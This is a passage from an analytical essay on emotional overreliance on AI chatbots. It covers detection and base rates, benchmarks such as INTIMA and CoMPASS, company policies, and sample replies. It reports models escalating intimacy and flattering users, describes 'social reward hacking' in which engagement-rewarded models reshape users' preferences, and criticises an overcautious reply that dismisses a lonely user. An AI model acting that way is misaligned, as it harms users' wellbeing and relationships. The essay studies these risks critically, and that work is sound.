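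Developers can make the defaults safer for everyone or add protections for users they identify as being at risk. The choice depends largely on how much a protection would inconvenience people who don't need it. They would barely be affected if a chatbot said a plain goodbye, made no claim to have feelings, and questioned reckless plans. Reducing its warmth would make it somewhat less enjoyable, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues found no clear average health benefit from warmth. Safer defaults also reach users whose requests show no sign of risk, such as someone asking for a recipe.

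Vecchione and colleagues favour protections of this kind because crisis detection often takes effect after months of growing reliance. They propose limits on repetitive emotional conversations, stopping points that users set themselves, and a change of pace in long chats. These ideas are untested, and some have drawbacks. For example, a time limit that helps a student get to sleep could also cut off someone who is frightened and alone.

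Targeted protection makes more sense when a measure would be intrusive or would take something valuable from other users. Few adults would accept a ban on romantic role-play designed for 13-year-olds, or want a chatbot to contact their family whenever they sounded sad. But targeting depends on identification, whether by an age check or by signs in the conversation, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users showing suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a group of 100,000 users would include 150 at risk:

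- correct flags: 150 × 0.90 = 135
- false alarms: 99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 999

Only about 12% of the 1,134 flagged users would be at risk, and the detector would still miss 15 others who were at risk. A company could reasonably ask every flagged user whether they were safe, since a mistaken question does little harm, but it could not reasonably send the police to all of them.

Users could also choose protections while they are well. Some psychiatric patients already write advance directives, which set out how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. Similarly, someone with bipolar disorder who is well in March could tell a chatbot to question any plan to empty his savings and to suggest that he phone his sister. This would work only if he couldn't switch it off instantly in June, when he is manic and certain that he has never felt better.

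## How emotional overreliance is detected in conversations

Reviewers can miss emotional overreliance if they read only one reply at a time. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was too sharp with a colleague, and it says it doesn't sound like it and suggests saying something friendly in the morning. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with that reply. But if she asks something similar every evening for two months, until she can't settle any disagreement at work without consulting the chatbot, her reliance has become a problem, even if each reply is reasonable.

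Most safety tests check one reply at a time for something harmful. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this misses risks that build up over exchanges that each look harmless. Singh and colleagues describe how this can happen even within one conversation. The user treats the chatbot as slightly more than a tool, the chatbot goes along with it, and the user builds on that in the next message. In one of their tests, an AI playing a widowed retiree called Ray opened with small talk. By the tenth exchange, Gemini 3 Flash told him, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray."

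Outside researchers seldom see overreliance develop in real conversations, because chats are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated users to look for the right moment to intervene. Court documents cover the worst cases, so they can't show how often the same early signs lead to no harm.

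### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

In November 2026, Nguyen's team published the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which lists things an observer can look for in a transcript. The researchers screened 417 papers on people's reliance on AI, kept 44, and turned the concerns in them into 14 behaviours. They separately listed 35 harms, ranging from sadness to divorce, using another 69 papers on people's relationships with each other and with AI.

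They tested both lists on chat histories donated by adults who used Replika or Character.AI and had taken part in Hwang and colleagues' survey. After removing histories that were purely role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five coders labelled every user message in each conversation, and the team kept the labels that most coders supported. The table shows eight of the 14 behaviours.

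| Behaviour | What the user does | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 58 |
| Sharing private life | Discloses personal matters, such as health or family trouble | 35 |
| Parasocial trust | Seeks or accepts its judgement on personal questions | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
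| Emotional deference | Lets it decide what their feelings mean or what to do about them | 13 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says it understands or supports them as no person does | 5 |
| No need to talk to others | Says it has reduced their wish for human company | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Tries to cut down and keeps coming back | 1 |

The other six are feeling less alone, taking on the AI's mood, making the AI part of one's identity, and three kinds of distress: when the AI drops its expected role, after a conflict with it, and at the prospect of losing it.

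At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages with such behaviour.

The 63.2% is not the share of people who were overreliant, because it would include someone who once told a chatbot about a row with her mother. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes a problem, and that combinations and repetition matter more. The two most common behaviours, treating the AI as a companion and sharing private life, made up 62% of all instances. The behaviours closest to the researchers' own definition of overreliance, such as compulsive return and withdrawal from other people, were among the rarest.

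### What counts as harm

The coders recorded a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. A man telling a chatbot he is miserable about losing his job would not count as relational harm. The coders did record a harm when a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it responded by asking his name. He said he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening.

The coders found such harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Negative emotions were the most common kind, followed by dependency. Because the researchers listed dependency as a harm and emotional dependence as a behaviour, some of the overlap they found between overreliance and harm comes from counting much the same thing twice.

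A harmful moment can occur without a bad reply from the chatbot. One chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A system that checked only for bad advice would have missed her distress.

Because transcripts often don't show whom a user has stopped seeing, the true rate of harm among these donors could be well above 10.5%. People who donate their chats may also differ from those who would be embarrassed to. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had histories spanning a few hours or less, although the average was 92 days. The study is therefore much more informative about what overreliance looks like in a message than about how it develops over weeks.

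### How well software recognises the behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the behaviours the coders had found. They ran a separate detector for each behaviour. Each detector classified one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side as context.

The researchers scored each detector using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds). They considered a detector satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 for recognising the behaviour and if the average of that score and its score for recognising the behaviour's absence was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and settings met both thresholds.

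Every detector missed every case of two behaviours, "no need to talk to others" and "compulsive return". There were only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the test is weak evidence about whether software could learn to recognise them. Success on rare behaviours is similarly uncertain. One detector scored a perfect 1.0 on "feeling less alone", but that score was based on seven messages from four conversations.

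The detectors probably did better in this test than they would in a real product. The researchers picked the best settings for each behaviour using the same conversations they used to report the results. The detectors could also read the five messages after the one they were judging, which a live detector couldn't do.

The test set differed most from the full set of conversations in how common the behaviours were. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers made one in five test messages a real case. With its simplest prompt, Kimi found 86% of the messages in which users shared their private lives, and 76% of the messages it flagged were real cases. In the full set, fewer than one message in 20 was a real case, so at the same error rates only about 39% of Kimi's flags would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because half the negative examples in the test contained other overreliance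 behaviours and were deliberately hard. But sharing private life was the most common behaviour, and at the same error rates an even smaller share of flags would be correct for rarer ones.

### How common heightened attachment is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Gizmodo calculated that these rates amounted to about 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week. That averages four or five messages per person, so OpenAI apparently counts users on the basis of only a few signs.

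OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and it warned that this one might change materially as its methods improved. Small errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes alone would equal two-thirds of the reported figure.

The two studies measured attachment too differently for their rates, 63.2% and 0.15%, to show that it is about 400 times as common on companion apps. OpenAI counted users in a single week, including those who only wanted help with code or homework, while Nguyen's team counted whole chat histories from people who had chosen a companion app. The definitions also differed. Disclosing a family problem was enough to count in Nguyen's study but fell far short of OpenAI's threshold. The gap is much smaller for a narrower behaviour. Claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable appeared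 in about 0.13% of the messages that Nguyen's coders read, compared with OpenAI's 0.03% of messages for heightened attachment.

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. On their four-level scale, mild attachment means pleasant routines, moderate attachment means the AI has begun to replace relationships, and severe attachment means users no longer know who they are without it. They rated reliance, vulnerability and deference to the AI's authority the same way. Each of these was severe in more than one conversation in 10,000, and severe vulnerability was the most common, at about one in 300.

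Conversations with stronger attachment were also more likely to show signs of actual damage, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. But the researchers rated each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so a man who has a mildly affectionate conversation with Claude every night would appear as dozens of unconnected mild cases.

User ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from Claude users and found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

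### What an alarm is worth

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, the same share it estimates for suicidal intent. The hypothetical detector described earlier caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, so again only about 12% of the users it flagged would be real cases. Among 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million people, wrongly flag about 8 million and miss 120,000.

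The share of alarms that are right depends on p, the share of real cases in whatever the detector examines:

precision = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.01(1 − p))

The same detector can therefore seem far better or worse in different settings:

| What the detector examines | Real cases | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| A test set like Nguyen's | 20% | 96% |
| ChatGPT users in one week | 0.15% | 12% |
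| Individual ChatGPT messages | 0.03% | 3% |

Even if the detector wrongly flagged only about one in 740 unaffected users, half of the users it flagged would be unaffected. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The company should get fewer false alarms if it acts only when the detector flags the same person in two separate weeks. If the detector's errors in those weeks were unrelated, 92% of the alarms would be right, but the company would catch 81% of the attached users instead of 90%. In practice the errors would often be related, so the improvement would be smaller. For example, a novelist drafting love letters with a chatbot could set off the alarm every week for the same innocent reason. The company would also have to keep a record of who it had flagged before.

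A single alarm therefore justifies only a response that would do little harm to the roughly seven in eight flagged users who don't need it. The chatbot could ask what the user thinks before offering its own view. It shouldn't lock the account or tell the user they have become dependent, and contacting someone else would require much stronger evidence than a detector can give.

### Testing models instead of watching users

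Developers can also check a model for risky behaviour before anyone uses it. *Benchmarks* are standard tests that researchers run on many models, usually with invented users, so they don't require anyone's private conversations.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, began with 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI. They used these to define 31 behaviours, such as giving the AI a name or preferring it to people, and had three open models write 368 messages that displayed them. Each model under test answers every message once. Another model, Qwen-3, then rates the answer on eight traits. Four of the traits encourage companionship:

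- agreeing too much
- sounding human
- keeping the user talking
- presenting the AI as better than people

The other four maintain a boundary:

- refusing a human role
- admitting to being software
- admitting to not being a professional
- pointing the user towards other people

All four models in the 2025 version encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as human when users talked about love or friendship, but it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3 when users disclosed troubles such as grief or loneliness. Phi-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in response to these disclosures, so a model can acknowledge someone's pain and still mention its limits. Singh and colleagues report that replies encouraging companionship still predominated in a later version that added GPT-5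 mini and o4-mini.

INTIMA scores don't directly measure danger. A follow-up question can count as keeping the user talking, and sympathy can count as too much agreement, so an ordinary kind reply may score badly. Longer replies also tend to show more of every trait. Because each test ends after one reply, INTIMA can't detect a model that maintains boundaries at first but drops them later in the conversation.

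*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's ratings to replies at several points where a simulated user discloses something, and uses three AI judges instead of one. The three judges each gave a different rating only about 1.6% of the time. Using several judges makes the ratings less dependent on one model's quirks, but AI judges can all misinterpret a warm reply in the same way.

CoMPASS, the benchmark by Singh's team, follows conversations of up to 12 exchanges as a simulated user escalates. Control conversations show how each model behaves when the user doesn't escalate. In the hardest conversations, the user treated the model as human, grew attached to it and handed decisions over to it, all at the same time. Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting human qualities rose in these conversations by about a third of a point per exchange on a 0-to-3 scale, while both Claude models' scores barely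 moved.

The two AI judges ranked the models almost identically but agreed much less on how to rank conversations with the same model. The correlation between their rankings was 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but averaged 0.47 within a single model. CoMPASS is therefore better for comparing companies' models than for helping a developer find the conversations that went wrong. Twelve exchanges are also far fewer than a person would have in months of daily use, and the simulated users can't become lonelier or withdraw from their friends.

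Other new benchmarks assess how well models serve as companions. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from displays of warmth, for example by testing whether a model challenges a user when it should. Role-play models ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a psychological questionnaire that measures adults' anxiety and avoidance in close relationships, then tested selected models in conversations about support and conflict. The conversations are likely to be more informative, since a model can describe itself as secure and still plead with a user to stay.

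### The privacy cost of watching for patterns

A benchmark can show that a model tends to encourage dependence, but not that a particular user has become dependent. To find that out, a company would have to analyse the user's conversations over weeks, including what the user says about sex, illness and family members who never agreed to the analysis.

The company usually stores these conversations anyway, so the main new risk comes from the labels that monitoring adds. A label such as "emotionally dependent" is easier to search for, sell or produce in court than thousands of messages, and it may be wrong. A list of the users least able to leave would also be valuable to a business that earns more when they stay. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could use such labels to increase engagement.

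They propose graduated responses that fit the behaviour instead of a single alarm. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask for her own judgement first or offer several interpretations. If she says nobody else understands her, it could encourage her to consider other sources of support. If she is repeatedly upset by changes in its manner, it could remind her that its memory and personality may change again. A company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. Even a mild response may make a user with few other options feel that the chatbot is pushing her away.

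The mildest of these responses, such as asking for the user's own view, can be the default for every user, so they don't require a record of who is dependent. The most drastic responses require more evidence than monitoring can provide. The case for monitoring users over weeks is therefore strongest for the responses in between, such as privately showing a user that she has asked about the same argument 40 times this month.

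That message requires much less information than a psychological profile. The product could count repeated requests, show the user the count and delete it after a few weeks, and the company could bar its marketing and product-growth staff from using it. The company could also leave the feature off until the user turns it on. Some people who most need it would never turn it on, but someone who has already noticed that she asks the same question every night might welcome the count.

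## What role the AI should take and how it should reply

A count of repeated questions can help a user decide how much she wants to rely on a chatbot. The developer still has to decide how the chatbot should answer her, including when she calls it her best friend. That depends on what role an AI should have in someone's life, which chatbot developers disagree about.

### Three views of the role

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks developers should not make AI that seems conscious. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that existing methods could soon produce a system with fluent speech, a long memory, an empathetic personality and convincing claims to have experiences. He expected many people to believe such a system was conscious, and some to campaign for its rights, whether or not it felt anything. He therefore wants developers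 to build AI that doesn't claim emotions such as guilt and jealousy or suggest that it suffers.

Developers could probably make their AI systems less warm without making them less useful. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm and cold versions equally helpful, but using a warm one for a month made them more inclined to believe that AI systems have feelings.

Suleyman's argument doesn't rule out a friendly manner, and Microsoft has marketed its Copilot assistant as a companion. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has long studied people's relationships with machines, comes closer to the stricter view that AI should not invite a personal bond at all. She argues that machines that perform empathy lead people to expect less of each other. But people also form bonds without an invitation. In Kirk's trial, emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as warmth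 did, and people who talked to the cold versions were no healthier at the end of the month.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold a second view, that an AI may be warm but should add to a person's human relationships. The best support for this view comes from the evidence on loneliness. Someone who has just lost his job may need a kind reply at midnight, and a chatbot can give him one. But the relief from such conversations seems to fade by the next day, while two weeks of texting a fellow student made first-year students less lonely. A chatbot could comfort him that night and also make it easier for him to call a friend the next day.

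Moderately warm models produced the most attachment in Kirk's trial, which weakens this view. The trial did not include a warm model that also encouraged human contact, so nobody knows whether the encouragement would offset the warmth's effect on attachment.

A third view is that adults may choose AI companionship for its own sake. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told The Verge in 2024 that marrying a chatbot could be all right if it made the person happier in the long run. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants it to, but not to increase usage.

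The philosopher John Danaher made a more careful argument in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). We can't inspect our friends' minds, so we judge their friendship by how they behave. If a machine consistently behaved as well as a good friend does, we would have no more reason to deny its friendship than a person's. Danaher adds that even if this argument fails, a machine could still offer the lesser friendships Aristotle described, which people value for being useful or enjoyable. We don't usually ask people who spend their evenings on novels or model trains to prove that these hobbies improve their social lives.

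Danaher's argument depends on the machine consistently behaving well, but a company can change its chatbot's behaviour overnight. A human friend may change too, but no third party makes that decision or earns money from the time spent with him. The argument from choice also assumes that the choice is the user's own, which is harder to establish when the chatbot has been influencing what the user wants.

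### Why satisfying present wishes isn't enough

In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue that the usual view of AI alignment, as whether a system does what people want, is incomplete when the system also changes what people want. *Socioaffective alignment* concerns how an AI behaves within the relationship it creates with the user, in which the user's preferences and perceptions shift over time.

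Suppose a woman would rate an evening with friends 8 out of 10 and an evening with a chatbot 5. She is often too tired to go out, so she talks to the chatbot. After three months her friends have stopped inviting her and she is out of the habit, so an evening with them now seems awkward and she would rate it 4. She would still rate an evening with the chatbot 5. If it offers to talk tonight, it is offering what she would truthfully say she prefers. But the best evening available to her is now a 5, down from an 8 three months ago.

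The chatbot in this example did nothing manipulative. The problem gets worse if developers reward a model for satisfaction or time spent, because the model can earn the reward by changing what users want instead of giving them what they already want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call this kind of influence *social reward hacking*, the use of social cues to win short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

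They describe three dilemmas that a user faces: 

- whether to favour what feels good now or what will be good later
- how to remain the author of her own choices while something influences them
- how to balance AI companionship against relationships with people

They do not claim that one answer suits everyone. They draw on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and connection to others, so an AI that met one of these needs by undermining another would not serve the user well.

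There is some evidence that preferences shift. In the data that Shi and colleagues analysed, people assigned personal topics for four weeks became more likely to choose an AI for discussing personal matters. Some of them may simply have discovered that ChatGPT was useful, so this doesn't show that the change was bad. Friends, teachers and books also change what we want, often for the better. Developers need a way to distinguish influence that the user would welcome from influence that she would resent if she understood it.

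### Anthropic's test of reliance

Anthropic uses a long document in training, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that describes the values and conduct it wants from its model. In this document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks Claude for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude is fine. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

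They apply this test to emotional support too. Claude can support someone while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

The test handles many cases well without counting messages. If a widower talks to Claude about his wife every evening and would say, after thinking about it, that this helps him get through the week, he can carry on. A student who keeps asking whether her boyfriend's texts sound cold, and wishes she could stop, fails the test by her own standards.

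It works less well for the woman whose friends stopped asking. If she reflects on her situation now, she may endorse her reliance on the chatbot because the alternative has become worse. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, as when the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A chatbot could partly avoid the problem by asking about her life as well as about itself. For example, it could ask, "Is this how you hoped things would be when you moved here?" She could then compare the present with what she wanted before the chatbot had any influence.

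Askell and Carlsmith also explain why Anthropic avoids a fixed rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. Such a rule would sometimes produce a bad reply, for example to someone who saw her therapist that morning and wants to talk about the appointment. They worry more about how the rule would affect the model's character, because training on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model trained to recommend a therapist even when this doesn't help might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps the user, and then behave that way in conversations about law or medicine.

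This concern is reasonable, though the constitution presents it as Anthropic's current understanding and reports no experiment on this particular rule. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the approach also has a drawback, because good judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than obedience to a rule. A reviewer can easily check whether a reply mentioned a helpline, but not whether a stranger would, on reflection, endorse relying on the AI.

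Anthropic's approach conflicts directly with Suleyman's on one point. The constitution expresses uncertainty about whether Claude has some kind of consciousness, and its preface says that encouraging Claude to embrace certain human-like qualities may be desirable. But its honesty standard rules out even white lies, so however human its manner, Claude should not tell a lonely user that it spent the day looking forward to her message.

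### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. OpenAI (2025) included a section called "Respect real-world ties" in the October version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The section requires the model to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion. The model may not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships, and it may not initiate flirtation or excessive familiarity.

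Both "capacity" and "desire" matter. A teenager who practises every difficult conversation with a chatbot and never has one with a person may lose some capacity while still wanting friends. The woman in the earlier example has lost some of that desire, so a rule that mentioned only what users want would not cover her.

The section has "root" authority, the highest of the Spec's levels, so neither users nor developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI's guidance on supporting people in mental health discussions has only "user" authority, which an explicit instruction can override. The section therefore sets a firm limit on the third view of the AI's role, because an adult may have a companion but can't waive the protection of his other relationships.

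The Spec's examples are more permissive than the rule sounds. When a user says he is feeling a little lonely tonight, the approved reply offers to talk about it or about something else and asks what would help most, without mentioning other people. In the rejected reply, the model says it wishes it could hold him and calls him special. When another user says she may stop talking to all her friends, the approved reply suggests telling them how she feels. The model is supposed to respond to what a user says about other people, but it doesn't have to send users elsewhere just because they are lonely.

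A user who says he is developing romantic feelings gets a similarly mild answer. In the approved reply, the AI tells him this is OK if the feelings don't affect his relationships or cause him to withdraw from what matters in his life. This is close to the test of reflection, since he has to check those conditions himself. But someone who has withdrawn may not notice that he has, and the AI doesn't ask him about it.

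The examples leave the harder cases open. The rejected replies are so extreme that few developers would defend them. In one, the model says it sees the user as other people never could. The Spec bars the model from escalating closeness "proactively", but if a user asks every night for slightly more affection, closeness may escalate without the model ever initiating it. Singh and colleagues found this kind of gradual escalation in their simulated conversations.

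### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Of the new version's five core values, human agency and care are the most relevant to emotional reliance.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values of human agency and care. Human agency means the model should help people understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. Care means it should consider the circumstances of anyone its work affects, respect social and professional norms, and be dependable. Care in this sense is closer to a good nurse's conscientiousness than to affection. A model could show it without claiming to feel anything, so Suleyman should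 find it acceptable.

According to the summary, OpenAI mainly retired detailed style guidance. The summary does not list the rule on real-world ties among the changes, so the rule is probably still in place, perhaps in a different section. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

The most relevant addition he quotes is about reflection. The model should consider how a user might respond to information she lacks, consequences she has overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. If a man wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it shouldn't write a polite one instead without telling him.

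This guards against a misuse of the test of reflection. A model might predict that a user who chats for three hours every night would, on reflection, want to stop, and then give her shorter, duller replies to make her stop. Under the new text, the model should raise the matter with her and let her decide. The constitution implies much the same limit by requiring honesty and warning against paternalism, but OpenAI's wording is more direct.

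Removing style guidance could cause problems for emotionally vulnerable users. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, and some people prefer a chatbot that gushes. In Kirk's trial, a change in manner was enough to increase attachment, so treating warmth as a matter of taste may be a mistake. The new section on context could make this worse or better, depending on how the model applies it. If memory records that a user once asked for pet names after a breakup, a model that generalises from this might still call her "darling" a year later. Mowshowitz notes that the section warns against overgeneralising.

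He also regrets the loss of the instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which he thinks were never just a matter of style. He criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism applies equally to the 2025 examples on loneliness.

A company's published rules describe what it wants, which may differ from what users get. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

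### How OpenAI trained the replies

OpenAI has described how it trained ChatGPT to follow its rules on emotional reliance. The company wrote a detailed guide to each kind of sensitive conversation, with signs to look for and examples of good and bad behaviour. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, which OpenAI then used in post-training and to measure the results before and after release. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the replies of different models.

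In one sample reply, ChatGPT responds to a user who says he prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. It thanks him, then says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It describes what people can offer that words on a screen can't, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is the best part because his reason could be anything from shyness to a violent partner, and the right advice depends on that reason. The reply is weaker where ChatGPT says it is "really glad" he enjoys their talks, which is a small claim to have feelings.

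OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the two versions of the default model that the company compared to 15 August and 3 October 2025. The update covered two other kinds of conversation as well:

| Subject | Fall in non-compliant replies in real traffic | Compliance on an automated test, August and October versions | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
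|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% (507 replies) |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% (630 replies) |

The results for emotional reliance all point in the same direction, but they come from different measurements. The traffic figure is an estimate for conversations that OpenAI's systems recognised, and such conversations are difficult to detect. The automated test used more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be hard, so a model that fails 3% of them should fail less often in ordinary use.

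The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated test did. On that test, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5, which might explain some of the difference. But if they had failed the new model on only 3% of replies, a 42% drop would mean they had failed GPT-4o on only about 5%:

0.03 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.052

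That seems unlikely for a model with GPT-4o's reputation, especially in challenging conversations. The clinicians probably rejected many more of the new model's replies than the automated grader did.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Across the three subjects, any two of them agreed about whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If each had labelled half the replies undesirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If undesirable replies were rare, chance agreement would be higher and the clinicians' agreement less impressive.

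This disagreement limits what "97% compliant" can mean. The score measures how well the replies match OpenAI's guides, and experienced psychologists might reasonably disagree about what those guides should say, such as whether the chatbot should mention friends at once or listen for longer. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so a mistake in them would affect both without lowering the score.

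### Results from newer models

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a broader test of how well models follow the whole Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 points, and another model grades each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant.

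| Model | Overall compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

The later models improved on GPT-4o but had not overtaken GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader and may have favored itself. There were fewer than three prompts per point on average, too few to show whether models got better at respecting real-world ties. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts are simple, everyday ones and that the overall scores don't weight them by importance. A model could therefore fail every prompt about lonely users with little change to its total.

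CoMPASS, the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, is more relevant because its simulated users grow attached during the conversation. OpenAI's models ranked second to Anthropic's on it, but OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so even these results don't cover its latest models.

### What compliance doesn't show

None of these tests followed users after the reply. If ChatGPT told a woman every week for a year that she deserved connection with other people, all 52 replies would count as compliant even if she never called anyone. If a man took the same message as a rebuke and moved to a companion app that never mentioned his friends, ChatGPT's failure rate might fall because one of its most difficult users had left.

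Better replies may still have helped many people. A lonely person probably doesn't benefit from being told that a chatbot understands her as nobody else can, and a company doesn't need a year-long trial before it removes such replies. But an 80% reduction in undesirable replies does not mean that dependence or loneliness fell by 80%, and OpenAI does not claim that it does.

To measure those effects, the company would have to randomly assign users to the old or new model and ask them months later how they were and whom they had seen. It could do this while introducing the new model gradually, if the old one was safe enough to leave some users on. It could also ask whether they had started using another chatbot, so that it didn't assume users who left had recovered.

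### One message, three replies

Suppose a woman who moved to a new city in the spring writes to a general-purpose assistant on a Friday night: "You're the only one I've talked to all week. I used to ring my friend Dana, but this is easier. You actually listen."

A reply that invites a bond might be, "I love our Fridays too. Dana never understood you the way I do. Stay and tell me everything." Here the chatbot claims a feeling that nobody can verify, criticises a friend it knows almost nothing about, and treats the user's isolation as something special they share. The user might still enjoy this reply more than any other.

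A cold reply might be, "I am an AI and can't be your friend. Please contact someone you trust or a mental health professional." The first sentence may be true, but the reply ignores everything she has said about her week. It also treats loneliness after a move as an illness. OpenAI rejects a similar reply in a more serious case, in which the model tells a suicidal user that it isn't a therapist and that they should find one. The cold reply may protect the company from criticism, but it gives the woman a reason not to mention her loneliness again.

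A warm reply that sets a boundary might be: "A week is a long time to go without talking to a friend. It makes sense that talking to me feels easier, because you never have to wonder if it's a bad time. But Dana can come round for dinner or tell you about her own awful week, and I can't. What's made ringing her harder lately? We could write her a text together, or you can just tell me about your week."

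The first sentence addresses the loneliness in her message before addressing the compliment. It uses a fact she has given and doesn't diagnose her. It also implies that talking to the chatbot hasn't relieved her loneliness.

The second sentence accepts her feeling and attributes it to the chatbot's constant availability. She said that the chatbot "actually listens", which implies that Dana doesn't. The reply doesn't endorse that criticism of Dana, because the chatbot has only one side of the story. It also doesn't claim that the chatbot is glad or touched.

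The third sentence sets the boundary by naming two concrete things the chatbot can't do, which she may find easier to accept than a general statement about the limits of AI. The "awful week" is there because friendship involves giving support as well as receiving it. Li's team suggested this was one reason texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot didn't. The sentence is still a little risky, because it will hurt if Dana has moved abroad or stopped replying.

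The chatbot therefore asks a question in the fourth sentence of its reply, before it recommends anything. Dana may have a new baby, or she may have been cruel. The user might also say that she feels ashamed of not having made friends yet, which would be more useful to discuss than the phone call. A chatbot that told her to ring Dana immediately would be deciding with very little information.

The last sentence offers practical help and leaves her free to refuse it. Texting is easier than calling, and she doesn't have to agree to contact anyone before the chatbot will listen. The reply gives no crisis number because nothing in her message suggests danger. If she had written that nobody would notice if she were gone, the chatbot should have asked directly whether she was thinking about suicide and told her how to get immediate help.

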